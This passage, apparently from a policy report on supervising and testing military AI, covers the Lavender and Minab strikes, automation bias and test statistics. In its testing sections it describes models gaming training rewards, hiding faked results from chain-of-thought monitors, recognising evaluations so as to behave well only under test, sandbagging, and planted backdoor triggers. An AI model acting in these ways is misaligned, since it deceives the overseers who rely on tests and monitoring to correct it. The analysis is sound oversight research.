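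Language models may add to the problem by making people more confident. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes a February 2026 Princeton paper that found a popular chatbot's default replies raised users' confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. If commanders respond in the same way, they could become more satisfied with their decisions without making better ones.

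### Twenty-second approvals in Gaza

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published the journalist Yuval Abraham's account of the Israeli targeting system Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said the military let officers rely on the system's list after staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found it about 90% accurate. Before approving a strike, an officer mainly confirmed that the target was a man.

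Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, quote one user who spent 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human". Another said the queue never ended, with 36,000 more targets waiting.

If a tenth of the list was wrong, Lavender had marked about 3,700 people in error. Confirming that a target is a man can catch the women among them, but not the men. More time would not have improved this check, because it did not test whether the man was a militant. The officers may not have been short of time at this step, since 60 approvals at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes.

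The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. Both sides could be describing the same practice if some units ignored a written rule. The officers spoke anonymously, and approval logs that could settle the question are not public.

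### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The building had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Livingstone reports that a wall appeared between the school and the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that the school had its own website.

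The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* retells what officials told Bloomberg about the Pentagon's internal investigation. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the building as a military facility. Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, and staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the site, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout.

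Many people were in the loop, but they all relied on the same wrong record. If five independent reviews each caught half of such errors, about 3% would get through. If all five consulted the same record, an error that passed the first would probably pass the rest, so close to half would get through.

The analyst's doubt also never reached anyone who could act on it. US Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. He asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns and what happens to a target afterwards. The Intercept (2026) reports that US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. According to The New Indian Express, nobody from that team reviewed the site.

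Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. According to Gizmodo, anonymous officials told the New York Times soon after the strike that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. Albergotti (2026) likewise reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officers blamed analysts who had missed visible changes at the site or failed to update the database. The compound was probably on a target list that the US military had built over decades, well before it had Maven.

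The later reports from inside the Pentagon describe a less direct role. Also citing Bloomberg, Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. After the attack, the company built new tools to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

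These accounts are compatible. People made the original error and failed to correct it, but reviewers may have checked less carefully because they thought the software was checking too. This would be automation bias even if Maven never gave them a wrong recommendation.

Investigators have not publicly established whether Maven nominated the school as a target, how the system ranked it, or what reviewers saw on their screens. Livingstone reports that a language model inside Maven drafted legal justifications for strikes. No public account confirms that it drafted one for the school, but if a lawyer did review such a draft, it may have repeated the outdated record.

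A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. NHPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the school building was the intended point of impact. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there and had not adequately verified it. The mission called this reckless, not merely negligent. If the mission is right that US forces relied on this intelligence, an outdated database entry was not the only failure.

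The Pentagon had not released its own report by mid-October 2026 and said the investigation was continuing. Nothing public suggests that an AI system pursued a wrong objective at Minab. The case is evidence about supervision, and the missing check would have taken little time. An internet search could have revealed the school, according to Albergotti. At five minutes per target, searches for 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, or one long day for nine people.

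### How the number of nominations affects review

AI can produce more nominations than people can examine. In a hypothetical example, 20 reviewers each work ten hours a day, which gives them 12,000 minutes in total to review that day's nominations. A tenth of the nominations are wrong, and reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors when they have less time for each nomination.

| | 1,000 nominations | 10,000 nominations |
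|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 12 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Wrong nominations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of errors caught | 50% | 20% |
| Errors passed | 50 | 800 |
| Correct nominations | 900 | 9,000 |

Reviewers miss sixteen times as many errors as before. Most of the increase comes from volume alone, because even if reviewers still caught half the errors, they would miss 500. To give each of the 10,000 nominations 12 minutes, the command would need 200 reviewers.

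The commander may still prefer the longer list because it contains ten times as many correct targets. If her reports count targets struck but not civilians killed, they show only the gain. Those reports may also be slow to improve. The Intercept found that US Southern Command had no mechanism for receiving an outside group's evidence of civilian casualties from the January 2026 attack on Venezuela.

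Hill and Gerras expect overloaded reviewers to improvise. Reviewers may bundle many decisions into one, defer to the machine without following the review procedure, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. Bundling is easy to mistake for careful work. If the 20 reviewers combine the 10,000 nominations into 500 packages of 20, they have 24 minutes for each package, but still only 1.2 minutes for each target.

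Hill and Gerras conclude that human approval will not last in high-intensity war, and that autonomous weapons that kill without it are probably inevitable. Their evidence comes from psychology and the accounts of Lavender's users, not from measurements of review teams. They also assume that nobody can slow the flow of decisions. That is often true in air defence, where an attacker sets the pace and a person may have only seconds to decide. It was less true at Minab, because the United States chose when to open its campaign and how many targets to strike on the first day.

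A former senior military official told Defense One that the pressure to find targets grows as any war goes on, because forces use up the list they prepared beforehand. A reviewer who rejects many proposed targets then slows down a command that is asking for more, so she may reject fewer, even if she has the formal authority to refuse.

### Why a wrong objective is harder to notice than a fault

Reviewers are better at catching errors that look odd. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert. If the model labels a row of parked buses as tanks, an analyst who looks at the picture may see the mistake at once.

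A misaligned system's errors may not look odd, because its objective resembles the right one. When the city's air defence intercepts missiles over the villages, each missile is real, an interceptor is within range and it hits, so an officer approving the engagements one by one would see no reason to refuse any of them.

Abraham's account of Lavender may describe a real case. One of his sources said the people who trained the system had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A system trained this way could learn to flag people who communicate like civil defence workers. A reviewer who checked the same phone data would see the pattern she had learned to expect from a militant.

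Training a system on reviewers' decisions can make its errors harder to see. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, of which 60 look odd and 40 look ordinary. Reviewers catch 80% of the odd ones and 5% of the ordinary ones, so they stop 50 errors and approve the other 50, 38 of which look ordinary. If developers then train the system to produce nominations that reviewers approve, it can learn to make errors that look ordinary.

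In a good outcome, the system stops making the 60 odd-looking errors but still makes the 40 ordinary-looking ones. Reviewers catch two of these and pass 38. In a bad outcome, it still makes 100 errors, but they all look ordinary, so reviewers catch five and pass 95. Rejections fall steeply in both cases, so the commander can tell them apart only by investigating a sample of approved targets with evidence that neither the system nor the reviewers used.

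The same thing can happen without retraining. Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, notes that militaries test a system together with its operators. If the operators wrongly distrust a correct recommendation, developers may change what the screen shows until the operators accept it. She imagines testers who reject valid targets whenever something that looks like a school bus is nearby. Removing the misleading object from the display makes them more accurate in the test, but it could also remove the cue that would make them hesitate over a real school bus.

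Misalignment and faults differ by degree in how easily reviewers can catch them. The outdated record at Minab was a fault, but it looked ordinary to everyone who reviewed it, and a misaligned system may do something so strange that anyone would notice. But training a system on reviewers' approval can select for errors they miss, while rejecting obvious random faults doesn't make the remaining ones harder to spot.

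### When human intervention makes results worse

More human involvement does not always help. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that placing a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a US aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps her hands off the control stick. The flight computer sets the angle the aircraft needs to clear the deck safely, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots should stay out of the control loop but watch the launch closely.

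People can also misread correct data. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

Whether a supervisor improves results depends on the mistakes she corrects and the ones she adds. Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that she corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, she helps only when

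ec > (1 − e)f

Suppose a flight computer makes one error in 100,000 launches. Even a pilot who corrected every error would do net harm if she interfered with more than about one good launch in 100,000. For a targeting system that is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who catches half the errors helps as long as she rejects fewer than 5.6% of valid targets. If striking a civilian building is ten times as bad as missing a valid target, the reviewer could reject up to about 55% of valid targets and still improve the result.

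The case against human intervention is therefore strongest when the task is narrow, the machine has an excellent record in the same conditions, everyone agrees on the aim, and the person has no information that the machine lacks. A catapult launch meets these conditions, but choosing buildings to bomb does not, because a reviewer can find information on a website that the target database omits, and a mistaken strike can't be undone.

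The calculation also requires a trustworthy value for *e*. If a test counted the city's interceptions over the villages as successes, *e* would look very low, and the command could wrongly conclude that the officer should stop interfering.

Davidovic accepts that people should leave the loop where tests show the system works better without them. She sees no moral difference between approving a single target and defining a set of targets in advance, if the information is equally good. She objects to including a person who appears to exercise control but does not, because this distracts from other safeguards, including deciding not to use a system at all.

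### Loss of skill among users

Supervisors may lose the skills they need to check a machine's work. An officer who mostly approves a machine's proposals gets less practice at the work she is supposed to check, and after some years she may be unable to do that work without the machine.

Some of the best evidence on whether using AI weakens people's own skills comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in only 22.4% of patients when they worked without it. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months.

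Defense One reports that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the output, and rely on it even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". This habit may be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but either one makes the officer a weaker check.

Skill loss also makes it harder to work without the system. If the software fails in a war, the US Army's 20-person targeting cell cannot call on the 2,000 people who once did such work. Those who remain may never have learned to compile a target list by hand. An officer who distrusts the software's list would then have almost nothing to use instead.

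Replacing a system can be slow even after the government decides to do it. By March 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk and was working to replace them, but planners were still using them, including in the Middle East.

Armed forces can slow the loss of skills by having staff regularly do the work without AI and comparing the results with earlier ones. Kahn thinks militaries are unusually well placed to do this because they control how their people train and have decades of experience with automated systems. In March 2026, Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was maintaining its users' skills, or even monitoring how AI affected them.

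## What testing can show before a system is used

When officers can't check each of a system's outputs, their command of it depends more on what testers learned before it entered service. Armed forces have long tested weapons, but some of their methods work only if engineers can follow a system's logic.

### How a weapon gains approval

In the United States, a new weapon goes through roughly four stages. Officials first write requirements, such as the share of incoming missiles an air-defence system must destroy. In developmental testing, engineers check the components and then the whole system against those requirements, and fix what fails. In operational testing, ordinary crews use the system in conditions meant to resemble war, and a separate test agency judges whether it works for them. Once the weapon is in service, units report faults and engineers correct them.

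Engineers who can trace a system's logic can find faults that a short test might miss, as the Patriot timing error of 1991 shows. The software counted time in tenths of a second but stored a tenth as a slightly shortened binary number, so its clock fell further behind the longer it ran. Congress's auditors later calculated that the area where the radar searched for a Scud would be off by about 55 metres after 8 hours and about 687 metres after 100 hours. The Patriot battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours. An afternoon's test would probably have missed the problem, but an engineer who read the code could have calculated the error for any number of hours without firing a missile.

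A neural network contains no such line of code. As CNAS explains, its behaviour emerges from as many as trillions of learned numbers, and engineers cannot inspect them to find out what the system will do. This affects every stage after the requirements:

- In developmental testing, an engineer who knows that one formula covers all distances can test at 5 and 10 kilometres and trust the result at 7. With a neural network, she has much less reason to.
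- Operational tests can be few if engineers already understand why the system works, and need to be far more numerous if they don't.
- In service, a fault report may lead an engineer to a faulty line of code. A developer who retrains a network to remove one fault may change its behaviour elsewhere.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, can shift after a small change in the input, and depend in complex ways on the training data. The guidebook recommends involving testers early in development and using mathematical proofs where possible. It says standard software tests still suit AI that follows rules written by people.

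As issued in December 2024, the Department of Defense's rules for operational tests in *DoD Manual 5000.101* do not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, so they give testers no procedure for a planning agent built on a large language model. The manual states that it will be updated when test procedures for these technologies mature. Congress has since required the department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models.

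### What a clean test record rules out

Without a readable logic, testers rely mainly on counting successes and failures. Suppose they run n independent trials and the system fails none of them. A system with a real weakness could have been lucky, so they ask how high its failure rate p could be before such luck became improbable. If "improbable" means a chance of 5%, the limit is the value of p for which

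(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Statisticians call the result the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, and the true rate may be lower. A system with 300 clean trials may never fail, but testers cannot confidently distinguish it, from those trials alone, from one that fails once in 100 engagements. To show that a system fails at most once in 10,000 engagements, testers need about 30,000 trials if they see no failures and about 47,000 if they see one.

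Whether 300 clean trials are enough depends on the task. A supply depot could tolerate 100 wrong orders in 10,000 because it can return the parts, but the hypothetical city could not accept 100 shots at airliners.

The calculation also requires independent trials. Suppose the 300 trials consist of ten scenarios, each repeated 30 times, and the system always does the same thing in the same scenario. The testers then have only ten separate results, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%.

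Firing 30,000 real interceptors in tests would be too expensive. A simulator that runs one engagement a second would finish that many in under nine hours. Simulation makes it easy to run enough trials, but testers have to assume that the simulated raids resemble real ones and that the system behaves the same way in both.

### When war differs from the test

Suppose a share w of wartime engagements are of a kind that never appeared in testing. If the system fails at rate p in familiar engagements and at rate q in the new kind, its overall failure rate is

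(1 − w)p + wq

If a system completes 30,000 trials without failing, p is at most 0.01%. But if 2% of engagements are unlike the tests and the system fails in half of those, its overall failure rate is about 1%. The command then has no more assurance than it would get from 300 failure-free trials if the war matched the tests.

An unreliable system also has this problem, but a system with the wrong goal may fail in nearly every new case. The city's air defence would fail this way with relief flights from the east.

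The enemy also influences w. An attacker who discovers which kind of raid defeats the system will use it more often, so a weakness that would affect 2% of engagements by chance may soon affect half of them. A military can't measure in advance how often an enemy will exploit a weakness, the way a car maker can measure how often it snows.

Testers can search for such weaknesses by varying conditions systematically, for example with combinatorial testing, a method in the Department of Defense manual. Suppose a raid has 20 features with two possible values each, such as day or night and attack from the east or the west. There are more than a million combinations, but eight well-chosen tests can include every pair of values for any two features. If the system has learned to respond to direction instead of hostility, a test with a friendly aircraft from the east can reveal this. But someone has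 to think of including friendly aircraft from the east, and a goal that goes wrong only when five conditions coincide could still go undetected.

The manual also requires test data that the developers never see, so that they cannot tune the system to the test and turn it into another proxy measure. The data must include examples unlike those in training and some false or erroneous inputs. The testers base the data on existing scenarios, such as those used for defence planning, so the data can still omit situations that no planner has imagined.

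Testing can miss misbehaviour that depends on a hidden condition. Anthropic researchers trained language models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if the year was 2024. CNAS reports that these models passed standard safety evaluations and that further safety training did not remove the behaviour. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, 30,000 random prompts have a 3% chance of including it. The researchers planted the triggers themselves, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such triggers.

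### When the system recognises the test

A clean test record is also misleading if the system behaves differently because it is being tested. Fairly simple software can do this. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. People at Volkswagen designed the software to do this, but training could produce a similar rule without anyone intending it if good behaviour earned a reward only in situations that looked like tests.

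Frontier models can recognise tests from much subtler signs, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. According to CNAS, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, indicated that it might be in a test in over 80% of cases on some evaluations of misaligned behaviour. Its predecessor did so in less than 10%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. It had therefore behaved well in those tests partly because it suspected it was being tested.

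Anthropic has since replaced Sonnet 4.5, so these figures show how quickly evaluation awareness can rise between two models, but not how common it is in late-2026 models. A related concern is that GPT-6 Astra could underperform unnoticed when OpenAI told it to. A model that recognised a test could use the same ability to give testers a false result.

Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from testing even if the model recognises only some of the tests. Suppose a model recognises 80% of them and always behaves well when it does. Of 300 clean trials, only 60 then show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in war rises from 1% to 5%, or up to 500 failures in 10,000 engagements. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no bound. A model that recognises tests will not necessarily misbehave in war, since an aligned model would behave the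 same way whether or not it recognised the test.

The risk that a system will recognize a test matters most for language-model agents that read messages and documents, and hardly arises for a guidance module that tracks a truck in a camera image. Military exercises contain many clues that they are not real. Staff often begin exercise messages with the word "exercise" so that nobody mistakes them for real orders. Removing the label would make the test more realistic for the model, but someone outside the exercise might then believe that an attack was under way. Place names, dates and the absence of matching news reports could also reveal the exercise.

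CNAS recommends test environments that closely reproduce real national security systems, such as the simulated networks on which cyber units train. Testers could also replay recorded traffic from a past operation to a model that has no access to the outside world. This removes many clues that the model is being tested, though it might detect that its actions have no effect on what happens next.

The think tank also recommends a test that works even if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. A team of people plays a misaligned model, with the same access the model would have, such as the ability to send emails or change code, and looks for a way to do harm without triggering the safeguards. If the team succeeds, the command knows that its safeguards are too weak for a misaligned model, whether or not it has one. Failure shows only that this team found no way through, and a more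 capable model might still find one.

### Why penalising bad reasoning can hide the problem

Testers, like monitors, can read a model's chain of thought. If a model writes that it will fake a test result, the tester knows that something is wrong and what to look for. Penalising such reasoning during training seems sensible.

If trainers penalize a model for mentioning faked results in its written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by not faking results or by not writing about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest work earns 60 points and a faked result earns 90 because the scoring does not detect the fake. If trainers deduct 50 points when the reasoning mentions faking, a faked result earns 40 points with the mention and still earns 90 without it.

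| What the model does | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 60 | 60 |
| Fakes the result and writes about it | 90 | 40 |
| Fakes the result and doesn't mention it | 90 | 90 |

Before the penalty is added, training rewards faking equally whether or not the system mentions it. Afterwards, training favours faking without mentioning it, so testers lose their warning and the false results continue. To make honesty the best choice, trainers would have to improve the scoring until a faked result earned fewer than 60 points.

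Light training against bad reasoning may still help, because dropping a bad plan may be easier to learn than hiding it. CNAS warns that more aggressive training is more likely to hide problems, and it extends this warning to government buyers. If an armed force rejects every model whose reasoning contains signs of misbehaviour, developers have a commercial reason to train those signs away. Suppose one model's reasoning mentions cheating in five of 1,000 test tasks and a competing model's never does. The second model may be more honest, or its reasoning may just reveal less, so the buyer also needs to check what both models did.

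Buyers therefore have a reason to welcome some incriminating reasoning from a model under test, as long as the developer investigates its cause. An official would still find it awkward to justify buying a model that wrote about deceiving its users.

### Models that change faster than tests

The January 2026 strategy set a goal for the Department of Defense to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Suppose a test unit can stage 20 realistic engagements a day, with a trained crew and real equipment. In 30 days it could complete 600 engagements, which can at best show that the failure rate is below 0.5%. Completing 30,000 would take 1,500 days, or just over four years. If the supplier released a new model every six months, it would have released about eight newer models by then.

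Testers can still use results from an earlier version of a system if they have reason to think that the new version behaves the same way. The Department of Defense guidebook lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons why test teams struggle to draw general conclusions from particular tests. Even a unit that only rewrites its instructions to a model may need to test it again. In the crisis simulations, one added instruction cut a model's average escalation score by more than half.

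Testers can save time with differential testing, which means running the old and new versions of a system on the same inputs and examining only the cases where they differ. If the two versions disagree in 0.5% of 30,000 simulated engagements, people need to examine 150 cases, which takes 25 hours at ten minutes each. This is a practical way to find new faults introduced by an update, but it cannot reveal a wrong objective that both versions share.

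Slower deployment also carries risk. If the new model is better at telling airliners from missiles, the city relies on the worse one for every month of testing. The choice between deploying and testing longer is easiest when the older model works adequately, and hardest when the enemy has already found a way around it.

### Continuous benchmarking and monitoring in use

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets testers compare models and repeat the comparison after each update. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon benchmark models before it signs a contract and throughout their use. Repeated tests can detect drift, a decline in performance as conditions move away from those in training. According to the memo, experts have not agreed on how often to repeat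 the tests.

Military benchmarks are scarce. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* reports that the number of benchmarking studies of language models in a public archive of research papers grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. About 2% concerned defence, or roughly 160 in 2025 if the share was constant, and most of the defence studies dealt with cyberattacks or biological risks. Governments may have secret benchmarks that do not appear in a public archive, but CSIS reports that the Pentagon's published guidelines lack an active collection of tests based on military work.

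Testers may also learn little about military usefulness from a high benchmark score. CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. A model could label 99% of vehicles correctly and still slow an analyst down with false alarms. CSIS proposes *uplift studies*, in which people do the same task with and without the AI system. For the city, one group of crews would defend against simulated raids with the system and another without it, and the testers would compare deaths, lost airliners and remaining interceptors. This would measure usefulness directly, and including the villages in the count could also reveal the misalignment.

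Testing a system with the people who will use it can reveal problems that a test of the software alone would miss. In a US programme to develop AI for air combat, expert pilots could override the software but often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Monitoring a system in service involves less guesswork than testing it beforehand, because the conditions are real and the model is less likely to find signs of a test. If a system fails in 1% of its uses and people reliably check every result, they have a 63% chance of seeing a failure in the first 100 uses and a 95% chance in the first 300. At 100 uses a day, they would probably see a failure that the original tests had missed within three days.

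Users who check a system's results after deployment discover its faults through real failures. If they check only 5% of the results, the system will on average have failed 20 times by the time they catch one. A translation office can accept this because it can correct the model and redo the work. A military command that discovers the fault by striking a school or an airliner cannot undo the harm, and if the strike was in enemy territory, it may never learn what it hit.

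A safer arrangement is to run a new system on live data before it can influence operations. The city's command could feed radar data to a new version, record what it would have done, and compare this with what the existing system and its crew did. Each night would add real cases without risking an interceptor. The method cannot show how the enemy or the crew would have reacted to the new version's choices, and quiet months provide little evidence about a large raid. Still, it would test an update in conditions that no simulator reproduces exactly, while the old version keeps defending the city.

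### What US auditors found

Continuous monitoring helps only if someone does it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's responsible-AI programme on 14 October 2026. The programme has six guiding principles, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

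GAO surveyed officials from ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives their main answers:

- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets.
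- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

Finding risks is one purpose of testing, so the first answer is less worrying than it sounds. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the other four officials said their offices had not identified any risks. Their projects may have been safer or less thoroughly examined. The second answer matters more for testing because testers check a system against its requirements. If the requirements don't mention monitoring or the ability to correct the system, it can pass every test without either.

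The ten projects cannot represent all 378, and GAO did not claim that they do. Some were at an early stage, when officials might reasonably not yet know how they would monitor the finished system. The other seven expected continuous monitoring. EconoTimes dates the survey to the summer of 2025, before the January 2026 strategy, so we cannot tell from it whether the push for speed changed the answers.

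Several officials also lacked the means to check their systems. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the review, reports that the Marine Corps could not use the department's responsible-AI tools on classified networks. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models.

The office that leads the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council where the armed services share their experience did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told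 GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they faced in that period.

These vacancies are in an office that gives guidance, so they do not measure the department's capacity to test weapons. The Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees the armed services' tests, has also shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it reduced to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, arguing that it did redundant work. The services kept their own test agencies, but fewer people now check those agencies' plans and results from outside.

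GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage in the responsible-AI office. The department agreed to both recommendations, but a GAO representative confirmed to NPR that it had carried out neither by 22 October.

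## Ways to limit a system while keeping it useful

Supervisors and tests can both miss a system's wrong objective, so a military can also limit the harm by restricting what the system can do. But any restriction may stop the system from doing something its commanders need. Nuclear planners have faced a version of this problem since the 1950s.

### Always and never

In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) describes two demands on nuclear command. The weapons must always be available when the president orders their use, even after a surprise attack, because an enemy who could disable them would have a reason to strike first. They must also never go off by accident or without authority. A measure that helps meet one demand can make the other harder to meet, a problem Feaver calls the *always/never dilemma*.

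A *permissive action link* is a coded lock that keeps a weapon disabled until someone enters the right number. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962) committed the United States to fitting these locks to all its nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. An attached memo by President Kennedy's science adviser noted that any level of command could hold the number. If only a distant headquarters has it, a unit in the field cannot fire without permission, but it also cannot fire if the message never arrives. If the American officer guarding the weapon has it, the unit can fire as readily as before the lock was fitted, but the lock provides much less protection.

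Armed forces may put readiness ahead of control even when their weapons have locks. Blair (2015), a former missile launch officer, says that until 1977 the unlock code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, and that every crew knew it. The US Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable or launch a missile. In response, Blair cites a 1973 technical manual that shows the switches set to zeros.

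*Pre-delegation* favours "always", the requirement that nuclear weapons can be used whenever they are needed. The president authorises certain commanders in advance to use them under stated conditions. President Eisenhower first did this for air defence in April 1956, because a bomber attack might leave too little time to ask him. According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the US nuclear arsenal in 1961.

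Eisenhower later extended the authority to other attacks, but he limited it to the kinds of attack named in his instructions and to a small group of top commanders (Burr 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or his successor.

Feaver and Geers explain in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that pre-delegation is incompatible with a lock controlled by higher command, because a commander who may fire when nobody can reach the president must already have everything needed to fire. Safety then depends on the commander's integrity. They find the case for pre-delegation much stronger for defensive weapons, which have only a short time to work and might do less harm if misused.

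The hypothetical city's command faces the same choice when it decides how much automatic fire to authorise before a raid.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A nuclear lock only needs to check whether an order is genuine, because a bomb has no objective that could differ from the president's. But if the city's commander gives an AI system a genuine order to defend the city, the system may still carry it out by intercepting missiles over the villages.

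A lock on a warhead also controls a single act that should almost never happen. Air defence involves hundreds of acts in a night, and whether each is right depends on what the object is, which nobody can know in advance. A warhead does not adapt to its lock, but if the command blocks one way for an AI system to score well, further training may lead the system to another.

Feaver argues that in nuclear command, people matter more than procedures, and procedures more than hardware. Pre-delegation was tolerable partly because presidents trusted the officers who received it, and a misaligned AI system does not warrant that trust.

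Nuclear weapons are also easier to inspect than AI systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that inspectors could distinguish two outwardly identical Soviet missiles by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement shows what a neural network will do, and private companies change their models far faster than governments changed warheads.

Eisenhower's limits still offer a pattern for *bounded delegation*, which means letting a system act on its own only within set limits on task, target, area, time or force.

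### Narrow systems

The command could divide the city's defence among separate programs. One tracks objects, another predicts where debris will fall, and a third assigns interceptors. None of them can write damage reports or send messages, so a program with a wrong objective has few ways to spread or hide its effects.

Narrow systems perform poorly outside their task. Schraagen (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, notes that the expert systems of the 1980s worked well only within their planned scope and relied on human experts to handle what they could not. The city's tracking program cannot read a ceasefire announcement, so an officer has to change its settings. This limitation hardly matters for a module that steers a drone over the last few hundred metres, because the module never needs to do anything else.

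A narrow program can still score well on its measure in ways its designers didn't intend. For example, a program that assigns interceptors may favour shots taken above villages because those shots succeed more often. Linking several narrow programs can also recreate the problem if nobody has checked what they do together, even if each does its own task correctly.

### Limits on area, time, target and force

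Human air-defence units already work within limits. Under US doctrine, a commander can set them to "weapons hold" (fire only in self-defence or on a direct order), "weapons tight" (fire only at objects identified as hostile) or "weapons free" (fire at anything not identified as friendly).

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants limits like these for autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* points out that people who activate such a weapon do not choose or even know its specific targets. If they restrict where and for how long it operates, they have a better chance of predicting what it will hit. ICRC (2026) proposes limits on target types, duration, scale, area and situations of use, along with supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons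 regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 states agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on these weapons, but not to negotiate a binding treaty.

Suppose the city's commander lets the system fire without approval only under these limits:

- The object is moving faster than 500 metres per second.
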